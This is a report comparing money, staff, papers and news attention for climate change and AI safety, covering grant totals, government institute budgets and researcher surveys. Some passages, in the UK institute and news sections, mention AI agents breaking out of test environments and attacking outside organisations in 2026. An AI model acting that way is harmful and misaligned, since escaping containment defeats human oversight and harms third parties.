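Finance from developed to developing countries is another budget with a declared climate purpose. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put it at $136.7 billion in 2024, up from $132.8 billion in 2023. Most of this is public money, and a limited amount is private investment that the public money helped to attract. Abraham and colleagues found that international public finance fell by 6% in 2024. The two results can both be right because Abraham and colleagues cover a different group of institutions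 and also count flows between developing countries and between rich ones.

In 2024, governments agreed that this kind of finance, led by developed countries, should reach $300 billion a year by 2035, as part of a wider goal of $1.3 trillion from all sources. If the $300 billion target is judged by the OECD's measure, finance would have to grow by about 7% a year from its 2024 level. It grew by 3% in 2024. Down To Earth's *IHLEG unveils $1.3 trillion annual climate finance roadmap* reports that a group of experts advising the hosts of the UN climate summits put current flows at $190 billion a year and called them "woefully inadequate".

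Since then, rich countries have cut their aid budgets, which supply much of the public money. Total development aid fell by 23% in 2025 to $174 billion, the steepest annual fall on record. The United States, Germany, France, Britain and Japan accounted for 96% of the drop. Abraham and colleagues expect climate finance from national aid and development agencies to have fallen in 2025 as well, but expect an increase from multilateral development banks, which many countries own jointly.

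The budgets with the clearest climate purpose are much smaller. Multilateral climate funds, which governments set up to pay for climate projects, provided $3.4 billion in 2024, or 0.2% of the total. Philanthropy is too small to have its own line in the account. Private finance from sources other than banks, companies and households was about $12 billion, which includes philanthropic grants as well as money from pension funds, other institutional investors and unidentified private sources. Philanthropy in the account is therefore at most about $12 billion, though the underlying data may miss some grants. Coefficient Giving puts climate philanthropy at roughly 20 times AI safety philanthropy. Multiplying the AI safety grants listed for 2025 by 20 gives a similar figure for climate philanthropy, about $11 billion.

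### What remains thinly funded

The money is spread very unevenly across the sources of emissions. The table compares mitigation finance in 2024 with the United Nations Environment Programme's estimates of how much each sector could cut its emissions by 2030. The fourth column divides the second by the third.

| Sector | Finance in 2024 | Possible emission cuts by 2030 (tonnes) | Finance per tonne of possible cuts | Increase needed for 1.5°C |
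| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport | $492 billion | 3.2 billion | $154 | 4 times |
| Buildings | $359 billion | 3.2 billion | $112 | 3.7 times |
| Energy systems | $952 billion | 12.2 billion | $78 | 2.5 times |
| Industry | $28 billion | 4.4 billion | $6 | 31 times |
| Farming, forests and other land use | $8 billion | 8 billion | $1 | 153 times |

Farming, forestry and other land use could deliver the second-largest emissions cuts, but they receive less than half a percent of mitigation finance. They are neglected relative to their stakes, even though climate change as a whole receives $2 trillion a year.

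The ratios somewhat exaggerate the difference, because private spending outside the energy sector is harder to track and the transport figure includes the full price of cars. A government can also protect a forest with a law that costs it little, so a small budget does not always mean little effort. But these problems probably don't explain most of the gap between transport and land use, which is roughly a hundred to one. A more likely reason is that a solar farm or a car gives its buyer something to sell or use, while much of the benefit from protecting forests or changing farming methods goes to other people.

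The same difficulty affects adaptation, which received $64 billion in 2024, about 3% of all climate finance. Climate Policy Initiative's *Assessing top-down climate finance needs* had earlier estimated that emerging and developing economies alone will need $212 billion a year for adaptation by 2030. Even if all $64 billion had gone to those countries, it would have covered less than a third of that.

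Adaptation finance also depends on a few large institutions and projects. The China Development Bank provided about $10 billion of it in 2024, or 15% of the world total. Private adaptation finance fell from $8.6 billion to $3.8 billion in one year, mostly because fewer large water projects, such as desalination plants, were approved.

Adaptation looks more neglected than it is, partly because of how funders count spending. They usually report the full cost of a solar farm as mitigation, but only the part of a project that serves adaptation as adaptation. If a government builds a road and raises it above flood level, it may report only the cost of raising it. The total also omits household spending on rainwater tanks, drains and similar protection. Abraham and colleagues estimate that spending on the products most likely to serve adaptation is $17–25 billion a year. Adding it would bring the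 total to $81–89 billion, still far below the estimated need.

The poorest countries also receive little. The 45 countries the United Nations classes as least developed received $36 billion in climate finance in 2024, 21% less than the year before, and their adaptation finance fell by 35% to $8.4 billion. Their share of global climate finance, 1.8%, is slightly larger than their 1.4% share of the world economy. But they include 20 of the 25 countries most vulnerable to climate change, so the money is small compared with the harm they face. They are also less able to replace foreign money with their own. Domestic sources provided 27% of their climate finance, compared with 63% in other emerging markets outside China.

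The table below shows the main categories of climate spending. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up to give a total. For example, a grant to help a poor country build flood defences could appear in four of them.

| Layer | Year | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All climate finance | 2024 | $2.01 trillion | New public and private money for cutting emissions or adapting, whatever the motive |
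| Private finance | 2024 | $1.2 trillion | Money from banks, companies, households and other private sources |
| Household purchases | 2024 | $332 billion | Spending on electric cars, rooftop solar, heat pumps and efficient homes |
| Finance for developing countries | 2024 | $136.7 billion | Public money from developed countries and some of the private money it attracts (OECD) |
| Adaptation | 2024 | $64 billion | Tracked money for preparing for the effects of warming |
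| Public energy research | 2025 (estimate) | $55 billion | Government research and development on energy in general (IEA) |
| Least developed countries | 2024 | $36 billion | All tracked climate finance in 45 of the world's poorest countries |
| Multilateral climate funds | 2024 | $3.4 billion | Money from international funds set up for climate projects |
| Philanthropy | 2024 | At most about $12 billion | Tracked grants, in a category that also includes institutional investors and other private funds |

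## Money and people devoted to AI safety

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, launched a database called Trace in August 2026. It is the nearest AI safety equivalent to Climate Policy Initiative's account of climate finance. Trace lists more than 4,900 grants since 2007, totaling $3.5 billion. Climate finance exceeds that total every day, but governments and AI companies also pay for safety work from their own budgets.

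### Grants from philanthropists

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. The grants that Manifund lists for 2025 total about 60 times that amount. The table shows those grants separately from what Manifund expects funders to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Scope of the figures |
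| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly other donors' money, given on Longview's advice |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly AI, with some biosecurity and other causes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 2026 is an upper limit for all its causes |
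| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Estimates, because the fund publishes no yearly totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | AI safety research only |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and effects on young people |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | AI safety and governance, chiefly in Europe and Asia |
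| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | First funding round |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Some biosecurity |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

Some of this money goes to other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations at 86%, or about $30 million. The largest uncertainty is in the figure for Coefficient Giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its commitments for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with biosecurity counted separately. Replacing Manifund's figure of $409 million with $351 million lowers the 2025 total to $508 million. The lower figure may leave out some policy work, so a range of $508–566 million is safer than either number.

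Adding the funding that recipients report to the funders' totals would count some money twice. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The funders' totals probably include most of that money already. Even Manifund's list counts some money twice, because some funders give to other funders, but its compiler thinks the overlap is too small to matter much.

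A single commitment can also cover several years of spending. Coefficient Giving recently approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. If a grant-maker records the full amount of such grants when it approves them, its figures will jump in 2026, although the recipients will spend the money until 2028 or 2029. When commitments are growing quickly, they therefore overstate how much work is under way.

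### How firm are the figures for 2026?

The expected total for 2026 is more than three times the 2025 total, but much of it consists of targets and extrapolations. Coefficient Giving said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion, and that it had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. By late October, its public database listed about $287 million of grants for 2026 in the two funds that Manifund counts. Three large grants that it has announced but not listed there, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, bring the visible total to about $530 million. The rest of the $1 billion may be grants that Coefficient Giving has yet to publish.

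The OpenAI Foundation is harder to assess. It is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Across all its programmes, including work on curing diseases, it had announced commitments of $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million.

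Manifund's estimate for Longview shows how uncertain the expected figures can be. Longview's website showed that its lifetime giving to reduce AI risk had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June, so Manifund doubled that increase in an earlier edition of its bulletin to estimate about $350 million for the year. The current edition uses $200 million, a target from hiring material that Longview has since taken down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, underestimated its main 2026 round, recommending $63 million after estimating $14–28 million.

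Larger sums may come later. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, claims that dozens of philanthropists want to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. Some of that would be investment in companies, and none of it should be counted as resources already in use.

The growth also comes from few people. Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Coefficient Giving is trying to broaden its support. According to its chief executive's letter for 2025, donors other than the couple's foundation gave over $200 million across all its causes, not just AI safety. The compiler of Manifund's bulletin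 wrote in the summer that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Their budgets are therefore weak evidence of whether wealthy people in general have become more worried about AI.

### Government institutes

Britain has the largest published budget for an AI safety institute among those compared here. In its research spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The plan was to maintain current operations, and inflation would have steadily reduced the real value of the fixed £60 million.

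Ministers changed course a year later, in October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not specify a period. If the government spreads the money over the four years from 2026/27, the institute will have £90 million a year, 50% more than planned. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the institute's budget for 2025/26 was about $89 million.

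The institute also leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the fund at just over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, an average of about £450,000 per project. The fund combines public and private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

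The American institute is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year and allocated $10 million of it (about 0.5%) to the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the lawmakers who write the budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

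The White House's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). Congress was still considering the request in June. A separate House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because he thought nobody could yet know how much the centre would need.

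The British institute has much more money and staff than the American centre, though the size of the gap is uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the American centre's and its staff at more than three times. The published budgets for 2026 are about $81 million for the British institute, before the extra money, and $10 million for the American centre, a ratio of about eight.

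The British and American institutes together had about $99 million in 2025/26. Adding the whole Alignment Project raises this to $135 million, although part of the project's money is private and part may come from the British institute's own budget. Both sums omit the budgets of the Canadian institute and the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI law. They also omit most grants from ordinary research councils, so the public total is a minimum.

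### What companies contribute

AI companies have announced gifts to outside researchers. Besides OpenAI's £5.6 million, the chip maker Nvidia committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has promised $5 million. Leading developers set up a shared AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023, but Manifund reports that it appears to be winding down.

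Gifts of computing are smaller than their stated value suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits are worth their full price only if the laboratory would otherwise have paid for the service, and they probably cost the companies less than that to provide.

AI companies' spending on their own safety work is the largest gap in this account, and it could easily exceed what governments spend. A company with 100 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend as much as the British and American institutes combined. The total for the leading developers could be several times that, or much less if they count only work they would not do for commercial reasons.

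### How many people work on AI safety?

Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety worldwide, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical and 100 in non-technical work.

He listed 70 technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he checked the staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time workers. At large AI companies he counted only teams working full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, so he left out engineers who spend part of their time on safety. He estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40.

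Another reader objected more broadly that the true number of technical researchers was probably 50–100% higher than McAleese's 2025 count. His 2022 count had implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but his 2025 count implied more than 100 for the same year. The reader inferred that each new version picked up people the previous one had missed. A 50–100% increase would mean 900–1,200 technical researchers, and about 1,400–1,700 people in all.

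The inference is weaker than it looks, because McAleese had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size since its founding. An organisation founded in 2015 that now has ten staff would count as one person in 2015 under the old method and ten under the new one. This change inflates the estimates for past years, but it isn't evidence that today's count leaves people out. However, McAleese also confirmed that he had found more organisations, so some undercounting is likely.

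The change of method also affects his growth rates. He estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year, which is too low because his method ignores hiring by existing organisations. Comparing the totals of 400 and 1,100 gives 40% a year, which is probably too high because the second count covered more organisations.

Dividing money by people is a rough check. Philanthropic grants and the two institutes' budgets for 2025 total $607–665 million, or about $600,000 for each person McAleese counted. That is high, especially since his count includes company staff whose salaries are not in the total. Computing costs, training programmes and multi-year grants explain part of it, and people missing from his count could explain some of the rest.

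His count also predates the 2026 growth in funding. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work in the field, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. The British institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff. These examples suggest that the field now has more than 1,100 people, but they are too few to estimate a new total from.

### Safety as a share of AI effort

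Readers can judge the size of AI safety work by comparing it with climate work or with the effort to make AI more capable. If the danger grows with the power of AI systems, doubling the safety budget while development budgets quadruple may leave people less protected than before.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed such a standard in *Science* in 2024, calling on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities and, unlike the optimal budgets in Jones's model, was not calculated by weighing the cost of safety work against the harm it would prevent.

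Safety spending is tiny compared with total investment in AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Expected philanthropy for safety that year, plus $100 million for the institutes, comes to about $1.95 billion, or 0.27% of that amount. This percentage does not show how far the companies fall short of the proposed third, because the proposal concerns research budgets, while capital spending pays mostly for data centres and equipment, much of which serves paying customers. The $1.95 billion also excludes the companies' internal safety work, which the proposal would count.

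The gap remains wide even if only a tenth of the $725 billion provides computing for AI research. A third of that tenth would be about $24 billion, around 12 times the expected outside funding. To reach $24 billion, the companies would have to spend about $22 billion a year on safety themselves.

Whether AI companies appear to meet such a target would depend on what they count as safety. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous, and also makes it a better product. A company could raise its safety share from 5% to 30% by moving its reliability engineers into a new safety department, without changing their work.

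Public budgets have the same ambiguity. Gates and Szakal describe the larger budget for the American centre as a way to speed up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI, and to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The British government argues that alignment research will build public trust and so encourage people to use AI.

Britain's 2026 budget contains £160 million of new spending on AI safety, or £325 million if biosecurity is included. The AI Security Institute's extra £120 million clearly counts as AI safety work. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents caused by rogue AI agents. The remaining £165 million is for biosecurity, which includes using AI to detect biological threats and developing medical countermeasures against them. That would help equally against pathogens designed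 with AI and natural ones.

A count of AI safety work could include everything that lowers the risk, as climate finance totals do. One objection is that companies would do much of this work anyway to please customers, and another is that it may help them build more powerful systems sooner. Counting only full-time safety teams, as McAleese did, excludes most of this commercial work but also some work that matters.

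The definition of AI safety affects any comparison with climate change. If AI safety spending were counted as broadly as climate spending, the total would include commercial spending on content filters, reliability and security, and would be far larger than the sum of grants and institute budgets.

### Like-for-like ratios

Each ratio below divides a climate figure by the closest available AI safety figure. The years differ slightly, and the ranges reflect uncertainty in the AI safety totals.

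| Layer | Climate change | AI safety | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All recorded money | $2.1 trillion (2025 estimate) | $607–665 million (2025) | 3,200–3,500 |
| Public research | $55 billion (2025 estimate) | $99–135 million (2025/26) | 410–560 |
| Philanthropy | At most about $12 billion (2024) | $508–566 million (2025) | At most about 21–24 |
| People, including industry | 16.2 million (2023) | 1,100–1,700 (2025) | 9,500–14,700 |
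| People, research only | About 220,000 (illustrative) | 1,100–1,700 (2025) | 130–200 |

The figures in the first ratio are the least comparable, because only the climate figure includes companies' own spending. If companies spent $1.4 billion a year internally on AI safety, the ratio would fall to about 1,000.

The comparison of public research spending uses the IEA's $55 billion figure for energy research of all kinds as the climate total, but counts only two national institutes and the Alignment Project for AI safety. Both choices inflate the ratio of climate to AI safety spending. The $55 billion also omits climate science outside energy research, which lowers the ratio.

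The philanthropic ratio compares the most similar kinds of money, since both sides are mostly gifts. It is also changing fastest. If funders give AI safety the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 and climate giving stays at $12 billion, the ratio will fall to between 6 and 7.

The 16.2 million figure is the United Nations' count of jobs in renewable energy, most of them in industry. These include installing solar panels, and AI safety has few comparable jobs. The last row is meant to be a fairer comparison. If each job in public energy research cost $250,000 a year, $55 billion would pay for 220,000 people. Much of that money goes to equipment and demonstration projects, so the real number may be much lower.

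Climate change has between about 20 and 15,000 times the resources of AI safety, depending on the layer. The largest ratio is roughly 700 times the smallest, or about 160 times if only the money ratios are compared.

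## Research papers and news coverage

Recorded spending on climate change is thousands of times larger than spending on AI safety, but the gap in published research is much smaller. When both subjects are defined broadly, researchers publish four or five papers about climate change for every one about AI safety. With a narrow definition of AI safety, the ratio can exceed 50 to one. Paper counts are harder to compare than spending, which has a common unit, because they depend on which papers are judged to be about each subject.

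The simplest method is a keyword search, which finds every paper with a phrase such as "climate change" in its title or abstract. Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* explains that any such search will pick up papers that only mention the phrase and miss relevant ones that never use it. Another method is to have people label a sample of papers and train a computer program, called a classifier, to imitate their judgements.

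Small classification errors can badly distort a count of papers on a rare subject. Suppose that 20,000 of a million AI papers concern safety. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly includes 1% of the other papers would report 25,800 safety papers, more than a third of which would not be about safety.

### How much AI research concerns safety?

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a classifier to find AI safety research among English-language articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 for 2018–2023. The yearly output of safety research roughly quadrupled over that period, but AI research as a whole also grew, and the share was still about 2%.

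ETO's latest figures, which cover 2019–2024, imply that about 3% of AI research articles are about safety. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the world total according to ETO, which puts that total at about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives roughly 1.85 million articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about 10% of AI research concerns medicine.

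The rise from 2% to 3% may partly reflect changes in the data, since ETO also revised its classification of research fields. Growth rates within the latest edition are better evidence. Nine countries are in ETO's top ten for both AI safety and AI in general, and safety research grew faster than AI research in all nine. Between 2019 and 2024, American safety articles increased by 66% and American AI articles by 35%. In China the figures were 365% and 119%, so safety's share of Chinese AI research doubled. Over the whole period, though, that share was 1.5%, compared with 4.5% in the United States.

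ETO's definition of safety is much wider than AI risk. It covers research meant to ensure that AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects", including work on bias, on explaining a model's decisions and on coping with noisy data. A paper on bias in credit scoring would normally count. But ETO mostly leaves out research on public policy, so a paper on a treaty to restrict dangerous AI probably would not count. The classifier also makes errors. ETO's analysts trained it partly on labels from automatic rules, and they accepted rules whose labels were right as little as 74% of the time.

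A narrower definition gives fewer papers but much faster growth. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, papers on the safety of advanced AI rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, or from 0.3% to 6.1% of all accepted papers. The share reached 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and ordinary reliability. The share is higher than ETO's despite the narrower definition, probably because the data cover only prominent conferences and run to 2026.

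More than a quarter of these papers concern interpretability, and only 9 of the 2,328 accepted since 2019 concern control, the study of how to stop an uncooperative model from doing harm. Much safety research appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, which a count of conference papers leaves out.

Most of the growth has come from outside the specialist organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers available in full had one. Because McAleese counted AI safety workers organisation by organisation, he probably missed many of the people who wrote the other papers.

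Published papers also give a rough idea of how AI companies divide their research. In ETO's data, 7–8% of the AI articles from each of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are about safety. That is well below the third of research budgets that Bengio and his co-authors proposed. The true share of effort may be even lower, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their best product research secret but fewer reasons to withhold safety papers.

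### How many climate papers are there?

Estimates of how many climate papers are published each year differ by a factor of about three, mostly because researchers searched for keywords in different places. In *Climate change science is evolving toward adaptation and mitigation solutions*, Khojasteh, Haghani and colleagues (2024) searched mainly paper titles and added everything published in specialist climate journals. They found 129,494 articles from 1990 to 2021. *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* reports that output grew by more than 10% a year on average and now exceeds 14,000 papers a year.

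A team led by Max Callaghan of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had earlier searched abstracts and keywords as well as titles, and found over 40,000 papers for 2018 alone. Callaghan told the same publication that no query is perfect. A title search finds research centred on climate change, he said, but a paper that mentions it only in the abstract may still be relevant.

Pesquisa FAPESP's *Scientific articles on climate change* used a similarly broad search for the single phrase "climate change". The number of papers rose from 1,538 in 2001 to 41,421 in 2022, a 27-fold increase, while scientific articles of all kinds increased 2.6-fold.

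Carbon Brief started with the roughly 107,000 publications cited in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, rather than searching by keyword. It then added the works that these publications cite, the studies that cite the panel's reports, and the contents and references of 22 climate journals, which brought the total to 1.8 million. Many of these are not about climate change, and the oldest is a Latin edition of an ancient Greek book on plants, printed in 1483.

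A problem can have a large literature without being under control. Matthew England, one of Khojasteh's co-authors, thinks climate research would not have grown exponentially if governments had stabilised emissions 30 or 40 years ago. Khojasteh and colleagues also found a relative shift from the physics of the climate towards adaptation, mitigation and the effects of warming.

### Comparing the two literatures

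ETO's 2% or 3% is safety's share of AI research, so it cannot be compared directly with any of these climate totals, which count papers. The share would nearly double if half of all other AI research stopped, even with no additional safety papers. A field can also have many papers and still be a small part of a larger one. The table therefore gives yearly totals for both subjects.

| Subject | What counts | Papers a year |
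| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | Climate terms in the title, or publication in a specialist journal | Over 14,000 (recent years) |
| Climate change | "Climate change" in the title, abstract or keywords | 41,421 (2022) |
| AI safety | ETO's broad definition | About 9,400 (average for 2019–2024) |
| AI safety | Narrow definition, three conferences only | 744 (2025) |

The climate figures are about 1.5 to 56 times as large as the AI safety figures. The lowest ratio understates the difference because it compares central climate research with almost anything that makes AI more reliable. The highest overstates it by comparing every paper that mentions climate change with AI safety papers from three conferences.

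On any of these definitions, the gap in papers is much smaller than even the gap in public research spending, partly because papers differ greatly in cost. A climate paper may rest on years of satellite measurements, while a few people with rented computers can write a useful paper on AI safety. Universities and companies also pay for much of the work in ETO's count, and their spending does not appear in the AI safety totals. The paper counts are good evidence that AI safety, broadly defined, is no longer a tiny research field. They are weaker evidence about work on catastrophic risk, which ETO does not count separately.

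### Climate change in the news

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder searches news archives for coverage of climate change or global warming. It monitors 131 newspapers, radio stations and television channels in 59 countries, according to *US Television Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2026* (2026).

*Climate Coverage Falls As Risks Rise* (2026), a digest of news reports, reports the observatory's finding that climate coverage in 2025 was 14% below 2024 and 38% below its 2021 peak. Coverage in 2025 was still the tenth highest in 22 years of records, which began in 2004.

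The decline continued into 2026 and then began to reverse. MeCCO's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026) reported that newspaper coverage in January was 42% lower than a year earlier. It was almost level with December, so nearly all of that fall had happened during 2025. Coverage then rose in April, May and June. By June it was 13% below its level a year before, though coverage for the first half of 2026 was almost 32% below the first half of 2025, according to MeCCO's *It reads like satire* (2026).

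The fall is steeper in American data. The media watchdog FAIR searched 248 online news outlets for the phrase "climate change" and found it in 2.4% of stories in 2021 but only 1.3% in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). In the first three months of 2026 it was about 1.1%. Because FAIR measured a share of all stories, cuts in the total number of stories cannot explain the fall. Media Matters, another watchdog, separately found that climate coverage on the main commercial television networks dropped by 35% in 2025.

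Scientists were therefore publishing more about climate change while editors were running fewer stories on it. In *Media Shied Away From Climate Coverage in 2025 Despite Increased Reader Interest*, Lee (2026) describes a news agenda crowded with political turmoil and adds that readers had not lost interest. Max Boykoff, who monitors climate coverage at the University of Colorado, thinks journalists cover only "a very small and anecdotal selection" of climate research. They may pick up a study because it appears during a heatwave or has a famous author.

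Some of the decline could come from a change in vocabulary. If editors now describe a solar farm as a matter of energy security, a search for "climate change" will miss the story. But the wording would have to have changed in a great many stories to explain a fall of nearly half in five years, so most of the decline is probably real.

News about AI is harder to sort. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns stories about product launches, share prices and cheating at school along with warnings of catastrophe. Adding "extinction" to the search would remove most of the irrelevant stories, but also reports of AI agents attacking outside organisations, which are among the most relevant. A useful series would need a classifier trained to recognise stories about AI risk, and would need to run long enough to distinguish a lasting change from a few weeks of headlines.

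Most of the fall in climate coverage came before the AI incidents of summer 2026, so those incidents did not cause it. The decline from the 2021 peak began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI to a mass audience, so something else must have started it, though competition from AI news may have contributed later. The climate series do not measure how much attention AI risk receives, or how much the 2026 incidents added to it.

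### Does worry about one risk reduce worry about another?

Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that when concern about one threat rises, concern about others falls. Elke Weber applied it to climate change in 2006. If the hypothesis is correct, warnings about AI could weaken support for action on climate change.

Covid-19 was a severe test, because a frightening new threat arrived almost everywhere within weeks. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished. Because the same people answered both times, a change in the sample cannot explain the result, but the study cannot rule out that concern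 would have risen further without the pandemic.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but they did not find the same trade-off for worry. People can apparently pay less attention to a danger for a while without becoming less afraid of it. Attention is more likely than worry to be limited, because news bulletins have a fixed length and ministers have a fixed number of hours, while survey respondents can report one worry without giving up another.

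Critics of warnings about AI extinction similarly argue that these warnings draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version of this argument, in which talk of extinction makes AI seem more powerful, which attracts investment and so diverts attention from present problems. It questions each step, arguing that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and that more investment would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms.

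Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then asked about their concerns. Warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence that such warnings do not simply distract individuals, but leaves open whether they change what institutions fund, regulate or put on their agendas.

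That gap matters because the most serious version of the distraction argument is about institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and discrimination without neglecting either, but a regulator with ten investigators has to divide them between the two. Headline experiments also measure responses to brief exposure, while real news coverage can last for months.

Hoes and Gilardi compared two concerns about AI, so their result is only indirect evidence against the idea that warnings about AI reduce worry about climate change. A direct test could use the same design, showing some participants warnings about AI and then asking all of them about climate change. Asking participants to divide a fixed sum of public money between the two problems would make the test more informative, because they would have to trade one off against the other.

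## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers in four surveys since 2016 whether society should give AI safety research higher priority, using almost identical questions each time. In 2016, 49% of respondents said it should. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, 72% did.

### The question about priorities

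In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents chose one of five answers to the question "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its priority at the time.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much less | 5% | 2% |
| Less | 8% | 9% |
| About the same | 38% | 20% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 14% | 33% |
| More or much more | 49% | 69% |

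(The last two answers for 2022 appear to add up to 68% because of rounding.)

Between the two surveys, the share of researchers content with the existing priority almost halved, the share wanting "much more" priority more than doubled, and the share wanting less barely changed. AI Impacts finished collecting the 2022 answers in August, three months before ChatGPT's release, so most of the rise came before chatbots made AI a common worry.

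Support has changed little since then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported "broad agreement" in 2023 that research to reduce AI's risks should have higher priority. Support in the latest survey was 72%, three points above the 2022 figure, a difference that could be due to chance.

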